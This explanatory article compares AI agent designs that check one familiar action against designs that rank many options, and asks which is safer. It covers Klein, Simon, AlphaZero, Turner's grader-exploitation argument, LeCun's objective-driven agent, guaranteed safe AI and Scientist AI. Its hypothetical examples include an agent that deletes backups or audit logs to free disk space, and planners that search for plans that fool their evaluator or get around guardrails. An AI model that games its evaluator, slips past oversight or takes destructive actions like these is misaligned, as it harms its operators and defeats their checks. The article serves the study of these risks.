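# Safety tradeoffs between acting on one familiar option and comparing many options in AI agents

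## Two ways for an agent to choose an action

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions. It reads the state of, for example, a chessboard, a file system or a web page, acts, and reads the result. At each step, it can choose an action in two ways. A propose-and-check agent considers the action that experience suggests, predicts what would follow, and acts if the prediction is acceptable. A compare-and-rank agent generates several options, scores each one, and takes the one with the highest score.

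People who work on AI safety disagree about which design is safer. Some think ranking creates the danger, because a search through many options finds odd ones that score well without being good. Others prefer explicit ranking because a person can at least inspect the list. Others think the danger comes from the plans that achieve ambitious goals, however an agent finds them.

Both designs use the same parts. The **proposer**, usually a trained network, suggests actions, some far more often than others. The probabilities it gives them before any scoring or checking are the **base distribution**. The **world model** predicts what would follow from an action. The **evaluator** judges the predicted outcome, either with a number, called the score, or with a yes or no. The score can differ from the action's true value, meaning how good the action really is, and much of the safety argument is about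 the effects of that difference.

### Propose and check

The best-known description of this procedure comes from research on people. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 experienced firefighters about difficult incidents and built from their answers the recognition-primed decision model. A fuller account appeared in a book that Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), *Decision Making in Action*, edited. In the vocabulary of agents, it runs like this:

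1. Recognize the situation as one of a familiar kind. Recognition brings with it plausible goals, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.
2. Take the typical action as the candidate.
3. Simulate it: use the world model to predict how it would go here.
4. If the outcome is acceptable, act.
5. If it would work except for some flaw, modify the action and go back to step 3.
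6. If it would fail, drop it, take the next most typical action, and go back to step 3.

The commander skips the simulation and acts immediately in the easiest cases. In the hardest cases, events contradict the expectations from step 1, so the commander has to work out again what kind of situation this is.

In one rescue from the 1988 report, the commander went through the loop several times. A semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a highway sign. The commander first thought of the standard harness, imagined his crew putting it on her, and saw that they would have to turn her over, which was dangerous. He then considered a second standard device, a strap, and rejected it for the same reason. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from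 behind, and called for it. All this took less than a minute, and he never weighed two options against each other. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been better.

So a propose-and-check agent may consider several options, but it does so one at a time and stops at the first that passes. It also always has a candidate ready, which matters when a fire is spreading. However, it misses any better option that it would have reached later or would never have proposed.

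The stopping rule is older than Klein's model. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the economists' picture of a person who knows every alternative and computes the best. He proposed a chooser who examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it. Simon gave the rule its lasting form in his 1978 Nobel lecture, where the decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option ought to be, searches until one meets it, and stops. He called this *satisficing*.

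Trying one promising option first can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In the two positions Simon tested, a player who tries a promising move, explores the replies, and abandons it only if it fails could examine fewer than 100 variations.

Satisficing determines when an agent stops searching, but not which option it considers first. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which a chess player considers moves. Klein's model offers one based on experience. Its most important assertion, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on his own site, is that people can use experience to generate a plausible option as the first they consider. An AI agent that works this way depends heavily on its proposer, and if the typical action is a poor one, the check has to catch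 it.

Engineers can build the parts of the recognition-primed decision model separately. *On the realization of the recognition-primed decision model for artificial agents* (Danial, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a software agent with one module that learns from experience to recognize situations, another that uses general knowledge when recognition fails, and a third that simulates a course of action by estimating the probability of its effects.

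### Compare and rank

The simplest compare-and-rank procedure is best-of-n:

1. Draw *n* actions from the base distribution.
2. Predict the outcome of each with the world model.
3. Score each predicted outcome with the evaluator.
4. Take the action with the highest score.

Many choices depend on what comes after them, and then it helps to score sequences of actions. Tree search does this. The most famous example is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained entirely on games against itself. One network serves as both proposer and evaluator: given a position, it returns a probability for every move and an estimate of how the game will end. The rules of chess act as a perfect world model. (A successor called MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi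 by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, had to learn its world model as well.)

AlphaZero uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined positions through many short passes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides one pass into four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start from the current position and follow the most attractive action at each step until the path leaves the existing tree.
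2. **Expansion.** Use the world model to work out the new position, and add it to the tree with the proposer's probabilities attached to its actions.
3. **Evaluation.** Have the evaluator estimate the value of the new position.
4. **Backup.** Carry that estimate back along the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every action on it.

In the first phase, the "most attractive" action *a* is the one with the largest value of

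Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value that earlier passes found for the action, P(a) is its probability in the base distribution, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all the actions together, and c is a constant. Early on, the second term dominates and the search follows the proposer. As an action collects visits its second term shrinks, and the search turns to neglected alternatives or to whatever has scored well.

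In training, AlphaZero made 800 search passes before each move. When it plays to win, it chooses the move with the most visits, which is usually but not always the one with the highest average value. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the proposer keeps the search tree narrow and the evaluator keeps it shallow. The program therefore needs to examine relatively few positions, about 80,000 a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time.

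### Two differences that often travel together

AlphaZero differs from the fire commander in two ways. It considers many options, while he considers one at a time. It also calculates its choice at the moment of choosing, while his first idea comes from associations learned over years at fires. These differences don't always occur together, since an agent can think hard about a single option.

The second difference has a technical name. *Direct optimization* means solving the problem in front of the agent now, by computing

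action = the *a* that maximizes score(predicted outcome of *a* in this situation).

*Amortized optimization* means that the work happened earlier, in training. There the optimization runs over the settings φ of a network, across a whole collection of situations and good solutions:

φ = the settings that best map the training situations to their solutions.

After training, the agent only applies the network to the new situation and reads off an answer. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many years. Similarly, the agent does a large amount of computation during training so that each later answer takes little.

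Chess provides a clear example of both methods. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days. They then trained networks to reproduce its evaluations without any search. Some networks learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Others learned to predict the value of any given move. These networks run once for each legal move, around thirty times in a typical position, and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

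That second kind of network compares many options without looking ahead at any of them. When it is winning overwhelmingly, several moves receive the top value, so it may start on one winning plan and switch to another a move later. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes drew or even lost games it was clearly winning. To fix this, they had Stockfish, which does look ahead, help choose among the top moves.

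Four systems show how the two differences combine.

| System | Options it considers | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chess network playing its top move | One | Learned association |
| Language-model agent naming one action per step | One | Mostly learned association |
| Fast model scoring a supplied list in one pass | Many | Learned association |
| AlphaZero | Many | Calculation, with a learned proposer and evaluator |

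A chess network can belong in the first row even though it gives a probability to every move. In networks trained to copy an expert, those probabilities estimate how likely the expert would be to play each move. The network has not worked out where any of the moves leads. Even so, BT4, a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, reaches grandmaster level with its proposer alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

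Language-model agents are harder to classify. A coding agent that reads an error message and issues one command looks much like the chess network. If it first writes out several approaches and reasons its way to one, it is somewhat closer to AlphaZero in both respects, even though its operator still sees a single action.

Neither of the one-option systems is a propose-and-check agent, because nothing checks the action before it happens. With a world model and an evaluator added, either system becomes a mixture that proposes an action by learned association and checks it by calculation. Klein's commanders work this way. AlphaZero is also a mixture, so the practical question about most agents is how much they use learned association and calculation, and where they use each.

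### An example: freeing space on a server

Suppose a company tells an agent to free 50 GB on a server. The agent could clear a cache of temporary files, compress old logs, delete the audit logs (the record of who did what on the system), or delete the backups. Suppose also that the evaluator's designer thought only about disk space, so an action's score is the number of gigabytes it frees. The figures below are invented. A true value of 10 means the job is done with no downside, and a negative value means damage.

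| Action | Base distribution | Score (GB freed) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | 60% | 55 | 8 |
| Compress old logs | 25% | 60 | 9 |
| Delete audit logs | 10% | 120 | −40 |
| Delete backups | 5% | 400 | −100 |

The propose-and-check agent considers the typical action, clearing the cache. The world model predicts 55 GB, the evaluator finds that this is more than 50 GB, and the agent clears the cache. It never evaluates compressing the logs, which would have been slightly better because the applications would not have had to rebuild their cache.

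All four actions free more than 50 GB and would pass the check, so the check does not make the agent any safer here. If the agent drew its candidate at random from the base distribution instead of taking the most typical one, it would delete the backups in 5% of runs.

A satisficer can also choose a harmful action if it keeps searching after the safe options fail. Suppose someone cleared the cache yesterday and the logs are already compressed, so neither clearing the cache nor compressing the logs would free more than a few gigabytes. Both actions fail the check, and the next candidate, deleting the audit logs, passes. Simon wrote that when good options run out, a satisficer can lower its aspiration or widen the set of options. Here, the agent could lower its aspiration by freeing 6 GB and telling the owner that it couldn't reach the target, whereas widening the set leads it to delete the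 audit logs.

For the compare-and-rank agent, the result depends on how many options it sees. If it scores all four it deletes the backups every time, because 400 is the largest number. With best-of-n it does so whenever that option turns up among the draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ: 5% for one draw, 19% for four, 56% for sixteen. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions, is one attempt to soften this.)

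Tree search also ends up deleting the backups, but more slowly. In this example, each pass looks one step ahead, scores are divided by 400 so that they run from 0 to 1, untried actions count as 0, and c is 1.25, as in MuZero. The first 36 passes go to the other three actions, including 18 to clearing the cache. The 37th tries deleting the backups and gets the highest possible score, so the search keeps returning to that action for hundreds of passes. An agent that stops after 50 passes still clears the cache, which has 18 visits, while deleting the backups has 14. An agent that stops after 800 passes deletes the backups. MuZero used both budgets, 50 passes for Atari games and 800 for board games.

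Suppose we fix the evaluator so that it subtracts 500 for destroying data that nobody can restore. The scores become 55, 60, −380 and −100. If the compare-and-rank agent sees the whole list, it compresses the logs, which is actually the best action. The propose-and-check agent still clears the cache, which is slightly worse, but its check would now reject a stray suggestion to delete the backups.

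The designs also behave differently when neither the cache nor the logs can free enough space. With the repaired evaluator, the propose-and-check agent finds no acceptable candidate and stops. The compare-and-rank agent has no threshold for what is acceptable. It takes its highest-scoring option, so it will always act unless its designer includes "do nothing" or "ask the owner" among the options.

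## The view that ranking many options creates the danger

In the server example, repairing the evaluator was enough to stop the compare-and-rank agent from deleting the backups. Some researchers doubt that repairs will be enough in general. They expect any evaluator to overrate some actions, and they expect an agent that searches for the highest score to find those actions, so they would rather not build such agents.

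Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued for this view in a series of essays in 2022. Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI safety.

### An agent that aims at the rating

Turner's example is an AI system that should make as many diamonds as possible. One part, which he calls the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce and rates it accordingly. These are a proposer and an evaluator, and the designers train the proposer to find plans that the evaluator rates as highly as possible. Turner thinks this goes wrong as follows:

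1. The proposer now aims at high ratings. It pursues diamonds only as far as diamonds raise the rating.
2. The evaluator makes mistakes, and it rates some plans much too highly.
3. The number of possible plans is enormous. With ten possible actions at each step, there are already 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps. Some of them will get absurdly high ratings for reasons that have nothing to do with diamonds.
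4. For an agent that aims at ratings, those are the best plans of all, so it looks for them.
5. The more capable the proposer becomes, the better it gets at finding them.

Turner writes in another essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, that an agent doesn't care about diamonds if it cares only about how many a very smart person *thinks* a plan will produce.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't tamper with any equipment. For example, the evaluator could rate each plan as Albert Einstein would have after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein now, but there may still be a plan that would have misled him.

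Turner doubts that a better evaluator would remove the danger. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so a reasonably clever evaluator might stay ahead, but he argues that this advantage disappears when the proposer is trying to deceive the evaluator, because a capable proposer can model the evaluator and search for its weaknesses. His personal estimate was about 95% that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an equally smart proposer, and about 90% even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter. One reader suggested using many different evaluators and choosing plans on which they agree. Turner answered that the proposer would still be trying to trick all of them.

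He also noticed that simpler goals don't seem to make the problem easier. People know exactly what it means to pick five flowers, but an agent that aims at their rating of whether it did so could still find a plan that fools them without picking any. This suggested to him that the problem comes from the agent's design rather than the complexity of human values.

The design also sets two parts of one system against each other, since the proposer searches for ways to trick the evaluator and the evaluator has to catch them. This breaks the non-adversarial principle, which holds that designers should never run a computation that is searching for a way to hurt them. Suppose an AI system isn't ready to use the internet. Under this principle, its designers should first try to build a system that wouldn't do anything there even if it got access. They may then disconnect it as well, just as engineers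 put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor that they don't expect to melt down. If they rely on the disconnection alone, they are betting that a search for ways around it will fail, even though the search may include methods they never imagined. Even if the search does fail, it wastes computing power.

Turner objects to trained agents that aim at high ratings, not to using a grader during training. A reward changes a network's habits, but it doesn't necessarily give the network the aim of collecting rewards.

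### Going through every plan

An agent that compares and ranks options can run into the same errors without aiming at them. If it ranks every possible plan, the list will include plans that the evaluator overrates, and the agent will choose one of these if it ranks highest.

This design appeals to people because considering one more plan seems harmless when the agent can ignore any plan that is no better than the others. Turner agrees that this is fine for everyday plans. He might compare three research projects and reject the best one because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect such a mistake to be fatal. The problem, known as the optimizer's curse, gets worse as the list grows, because the plan with the highest score is more likely to be the one whose value was most overestimated. (A later section gives the mathematics.) The problem is most extreme for an agent that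 ranks every possible plan.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner explains his alternative with a story about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can choose what he will care about. Turner calls the boy evaluation-child if he cares about doing whatever his mother would *rate* as working hard and behaving well, and value-child if he cares about working hard and behaving well.

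At first the two behave alike. But evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets smarter he learns its quirks. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings than they should. He starts to put a little less effort into his work and a little more into being near the gym teacher. Later he studies the model deliberately. Perhaps he discovers that it gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to the plan of scrawling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees to the left. He cares only about the rating, so he adopts that plan. Value-child never looks for such symbols, because scrawling them wouldn't be working hard.

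Turner also described how value-child might plan. On the child's first day with his new values, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in math class. He sees that the conversation would be the cause, looks for a way out, and asks another boy about problem 3 of the homework. Like Klein's fire commander, he notices a problem, thinks of something that would fix it, and does it.

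Turner's rough program for an agent of this kind starts with a plan to do nothing. It draws five possible changes from a learned generator and accepts the first one that the world model predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until the generator offers no improvement. One critic asked why this didn't count as aiming at the evaluator's output, since the program keeps accepting changes with higher scores. Turner's answer depends on the agent being *reflective*, meaning that it can predict the results of its own ways of thinking. A reflective agent that wants diamonds can compare spending the next hour improving its manufacturing process with spending it looking for strange plans with enormous scores. It predicts that looking for strange plans would produce few diamonds, so it works on manufacturing instead. Turner and the critic eventually agreed that the program doesn't aim at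 the evaluator's output, but they still disagreed about how hard it would be to build a good agent of either kind.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis from the research organization FAR AI, also distinguishes the ability to exploit an evaluator from the incentive to do so. It rates both for training methods in which a helper system trains or judges the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the main system is trained to score well with a model of human preferences, the paper rates ability as medium, incentive as high and overall risk as high. In imitation learning, where the main system copies examples, ability is again medium, but incentive is low and overall risk is low to medium. The paper calls these ratings subjective and finds at least some risk in every method. It is also more pessimistic than Turner about training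 with a grader.

Turner's distinction doesn't quite match the one between comparing many options and proposing one. An agent that compares and ranks options could be harmless by his standard if its list is short and nothing steers the list toward the evaluator's mistakes, while an agent that presents a single plan could be dangerous if it designed that plan to get the highest possible rating.

### Planners can depart from their past behaviour

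Beren Millidge, another AI safety researcher, also distrusts powerful search, but for a different reason. He starts by distinguishing direct optimization, which calculates an answer, from amortized optimization, which applies a learned one.

According to Millidge, a planner with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it has done before. What it can find is limited mainly by time and computing power. The tree search in the server example shows this on a small scale, since it deletes the backups only if it runs for long enough. Designers can really control an unlimited planner only through the goal they give it, so they have to get the goal right.

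A network that goes straight from situations to actions learns the pattern in its training examples, and more computing power mostly helps it learn that pattern more accurately. If harmful actions are very rare in the examples, better training should make the network safer. The main remaining risk is that it generalizes badly and gives too much probability to a harmful action that the examples don't support. Its designers can influence it through the examples as well as the goal. Millidge expects its behaviour to stay close to what it did before, and he thinks sudden jumps in its abilities are less likely.

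This also limits what the network can do. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training text contains no such book, only present-day guesses about what it might say, so a model that had learned the text perfectly would produce another guess.

Millidge's argument depends heavily on where the training examples come from. A network that learns by imitating careful people would rarely delete backups. But in reinforcement learning, an agent produces its own examples by trying things out. One reader pointed out that with enough computing power, such an agent would try a very wide range of actions, including those a planner would have found. If it deletes the backups during training and gets a high score, it learns to do so again. Another reader compared training a language model against an evaluator with running best-of-n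 on the same evaluator. Training does the optimization earlier, but it still pushes the model toward whatever the evaluator scores highly.

Millidge thought future systems would most likely mix the two, relying mainly on learned responses because they take much less compute to run. He also thought that adding planners that directly maximize a reward would be more dangerous than making generative models bigger. He allowed that training might produce a planner inside the network without anyone noticing, which a later section discusses.

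### Who is attacking the evaluator?

Engineers call a safety property *adversarially robust* if it holds even when someone is trying hard to break it. A public chatbot needs this because some users try to make it misbehave. A LessWrong participant asked why a powerful agent's safety should have to meet the same standard when there is no attacker inside it. If the agent is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a massive mistake.

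Someone replied that there is an attacker, the agent's planning module. Suppose an agent plans by tree search, as MuZero does, and its evaluator agrees with people in ordinary situations but hugely overrates a few peculiar ones. The search favors situations with high scores, so it will tend to find the peculiar ones. This person was much less worried about systems that only predict text or human actions, because they have no planning module.

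An opponent objected that planning is a tool and the agent decides what to use it for. People plan a route to a bar or a way to get promoted. They don't normally look for the plan that would make them feel the strongest possible approval, and they reject some plans for being too weird. A reflective agent that knows its evaluator has flaws has no reason to look for them.

The two tested their positions by asking whether an agent that had learned to make real diamonds would switch to making Liemonds. These are hypothetical fake diamonds that the evaluator counts as real. They are much cheaper to make, so an agent could get a far higher score by making them.

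The first debater thought that training might teach a smart agent to avoid the fakes possible there, but that the outside world would contain new ones and a good planner would find them. Similarly, someone who cares about saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later. They would reach that idea through general reasoning, without any experience of simulated people.

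The opponent thought the agent would keep making diamonds. Liemonds require a different process, so the agent wouldn't stumble on them while trying to make diamonds. Because all its past successes came from real diamonds, its proposer would suggest things like studying geology. When it looked up diamonds, it would mostly find information about real ones. It might accept a Liemond if someone handed it one, but it would have no reason to invent them.

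This reply relies on a proposer trained on past successes, which mostly suggests plans of a familiar kind. The evaluator has also seen many plans of that kind, so its scores for them are fairly accurate. The opponent compared the proposer to a program that generates pictures of faces. If you generate 10,000 pictures and keep the five that a face detector scores highest, you should still get faces. If you search all possible images for the highest score, you may get one that looks nothing like a face. The first debater largely accepted this for a limited number of samples, but strong enough selection could eventually make even a good generator produce an image that the detector wrongly scores as a face.

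They also agreed that an agent needs a robust evaluator if it compares every possible future by score, but they disagreed about whether a proposer learns the evaluator's mistakes during training. Suppose the evaluator overrates blue diamonds and training uses its scores to correct the proposer. The proposer learns to favour blue. If the agent is clever enough and later finds a bucket of blue paint, it starts painting its diamonds. The opponent answered that scores for situations that never came up in training can't have influenced the proposer. That answer works for Liemonds if nobody made any during training, but not for blue diamonds, which did come up. The first debater asked why we should expect the proposer's blind spots to match the evaluator's mistakes so closely. Neither had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

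### Capable agents compare plans

Other critics doubted that a capable agent could avoid comparing many plans. Wei Dai, a regular participant on LessWrong, argued that an AI system that doesn't look for the best plan will lose in fair competition to one that does. He also pointed out that people already think roughly the way Turner recommends and still invent cults and destructive ideologies. To be as capable as a whole society, an AI system might have to search as many ideas as a society does, and it could come across dangerous ones just as often.

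Turner replied that ranking every option is a poor way to compete, because the agent has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. He said he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions and that most of the work is coming up with them. He blamed many human delusions on other people who work hard to spread them. But he also told Wei Dai that the example of religions made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

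A short list isn't necessarily safe either. Another critic pointed out that if an agent chooses among only two or three plans, we still have to ask how it generated them. Three plans drawn from experience with similar problems are very different from the three highest-scoring plans from a search through millions.

Another objection was that Turner seemed to be telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. That would work only if planning were not very useful, or if everyone agreed to avoid it. Turner said that he didn't want to give up planning, but that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks.

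### What Turner concedes

Turner thinks some ranking is safe. When he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he isn't searching for the highest possible fun rating. Ranking is also harmless when people write down a few acceptable plans in advance and the agent chooses among them, because none of those plans can do damage by fooling the evaluator. A small set of possible actions is fairly safe too. But if an action can be any three-paragraph description in English, Turner expects a smart agent to find some that fool its evaluator. He also thinks the protection disappears when we want an AI system to achieve things we couldn't have planned ourselves, which is often the reason for using one.

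Value-child can also make terrible mistakes. One reader imagined him learning some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him less distracted, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. Value-child can overrate a plan like anyone else, but he isn't searching for plans that he overrates. Turner also expects that someone who wanted him to be lazy, and who controlled what he saw and heard, would fool him. One desire might even lead him to misjudge how well a plan serves his other desires. For example, someone who wants a gold-plated laptop may dwell on how buying it would help the economy.

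The mother also has to give the boy the right values in the first place, and Turner admitted that he didn't know how to do this perfectly. He suggested giving the boy praise and M&Ms while the boy is working hard and telling him what they are for. For the diamond-making AI, Turner proposed taking a model that had already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collected diamonds. A critic replied that if the trainers once mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewarded the agent, it might end up wanting pictures.

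## The view that explicit comparison is the safer design

If training leaves the diamond-making agent wanting pictures of diamonds, its designers may not find out until it starts collecting them. The desire is somewhere among the trained network's billions of numbers and isn't written in any line of code. Some researchers therefore recommend nearly the opposite of what Turner recommends. They would write down the agent's objective, keep it separate from the world model, and have the agent consult both before it acts.

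### What separate parts make possible

In the server example, the evaluator was easy to repair because it needed only a single rule, which took effect at the next decision. If the agent were instead one network that had learned a habit of deleting backups, its designers would have to collect new examples, retrain it, and then test whether the habit was gone and whether anything else had changed.

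Engineers can also test the parts one at a time. They can have the world model predict the effects of deleting the audit logs, then compare the prediction with what happens on a spare server. They can give the evaluator a description of an outcome, such as 400 GB free and no backups, and check the score. After an accident, the same tests show whether the agent predicted the wrong result or predicted the right one and scored it too highly.

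A world model may also be easier to read than a skill. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They admit that whether this is true of other domains is an empirical question.

An explicit search also lets designers remove options before the agent scores them. If the original evaluator, which counts only gigabytes, were given a penalty of 300 for destroying data, deleting the backups would still score 100, ahead of compressing the logs at 60. A rule that bars actions that destroy data from the search would leave only the cache and the old logs as options, however much space the backups take up.

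Comparing options can also lead an agent to ask someone before acting. Suppose the agent finds a folder that is 90% likely to be a duplicate. Deleting a duplicate is worth 10, and deleting the only copy is worth −100, so the expected value of deleting the folder is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If the agent asks the owner first, the delay is worth −1, but the agent deletes the folder only if it is a duplicate, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that compares all three options asks the owner. A propose-and-check agent that accepts any action with at least a 90% chance of being harmless deletes the folder without considering whether to ask. Its designers could make the check stricter, but they would have to guess the right threshold in advance, whereas an agent that compares options takes the stakes into account each time.

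### Agents that minimize a written cost

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, designed a whole agent around explicit comparison. LeCun (2022) set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarizes its six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- The **world model** predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
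- The **cost** module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
- The **actor** proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory** keeps track of states and their costs.
- The **configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

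The cost is like an evaluator's score, except that lower is better. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which means that the agent can calculate how a small change to a planned action would raise or lower the predicted cost. The agent can therefore start with one plan and keep adjusting it to lower the cost, without having to draw up a list of plans.

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) described the goal as AI systems that are "steerable and safe". People steer the agent by giving it an objective function for the task, and they add guardrail objectives that it cannot change. Because the agent acts only by minimizing the total, LeCun expects it to respect both.

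The 2022 paper was a position paper, but other researchers have built agents with some of these parts. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions PlaNet, which learned a world model from images and planned with it, and TD-MPC2, which plans movements across many control tasks. Such systems are built to maximize rewards for fairly narrow tasks, so nobody had to write down what people in general find acceptable.

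LeCun's design is easier to separate into modules than to interpret. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, all the modules except the actor and the intrinsic cost are deep neural networks. An engineer who inspects the world model will therefore find learned weights, which are hard to interpret. Changing the intrinsic cost also requires retraining the critic, because it has learned to predict the old cost.

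This is also the design Turner warns against. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* objected that the agent is an optimizer by design, and that the obvious quantities for it to minimize, such as human pain, seem to lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. For example, it could eliminate human pain by keeping everyone unconscious.

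### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues approach the problem as bridge and aircraft engineers do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They doubt that testing alone can bring a similar improvement in AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

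They call their alternative *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts, and each can be weak or strong.

| Part | What it does | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system affects the world | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of judges | Formal rules covering a wide range of harms |
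| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

The verifier must approve each output before it can affect the world. While the system runs, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds any, a simpler backup system takes over and brings everything to a safe state. Designers can also approve the system for only a limited time, which leaves less for the verifier to prove.

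The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require the agent to rank options. The AI system can produce its output by any method, as long as the output meets the specification. The specification must also be one that the system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimize further. In effect, they describe a propose-and-check agent whose check is a proof. Their argument supports using an explicit world model and an explicit standard, but not choosing the highest-scoring option.

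In 2024, parts of this existed in limited settings. Engineers had written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and AI systems could translate some simple programs between languages with a proof that the translation did the same thing as the original. Other examples in the paper, such as an AI system that stabilizes the climate, were far from being built. For environments too complicated to model by hand, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyze. It cites early successes with the separate components but presents their combination as a vision.

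### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, proposes putting the world model in a system with no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system answers questions with probabilities and takes no other actions.

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. A neural network called the inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories about a folder fit the evidence equally well. One implies that deleting the folder is certainly harmless, and the other that deleting it certainly destroys the only copy. An ordinary network may settle on either theory, but Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of harm.

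This caution matters when Scientist AI guards an agent. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it.

A later paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divides the process into three stages:

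1. **Ingest.** Label the training data so that "someone claimed X" is different from "X is true". The system can then learn from what people write without taking it as fact or learning to imitate them.
2. **Predict.** Train a network, the Predictor, to estimate how probable a statement is given the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after people see its answers.
3. **Deploy.** Let ordinary, auditable code decide whether to release each answer, using the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

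The paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards those errors. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the proof doesn't supply either number.

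Much of the system remains to be built. As of 2025, researchers had tried the main methods only on short theories about particular domains. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the labeling stage but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The safety argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of it.

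### Measuring side effects against doing nothing

Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so some researchers have looked for a general measure of side effects that would penalize an agent for changes its task didn't require. Measuring change requires a comparison, so every such measure needs a baseline.

It is better to compare an action with what the world model predicts would happen if the agent did nothing. The state of the world when the agent starts work is a poor baseline because the agent would be blamed for changes it didn't cause. If a scheduled job deletes temporary files every midnight, for example, the agent would have a reason to stop the job.

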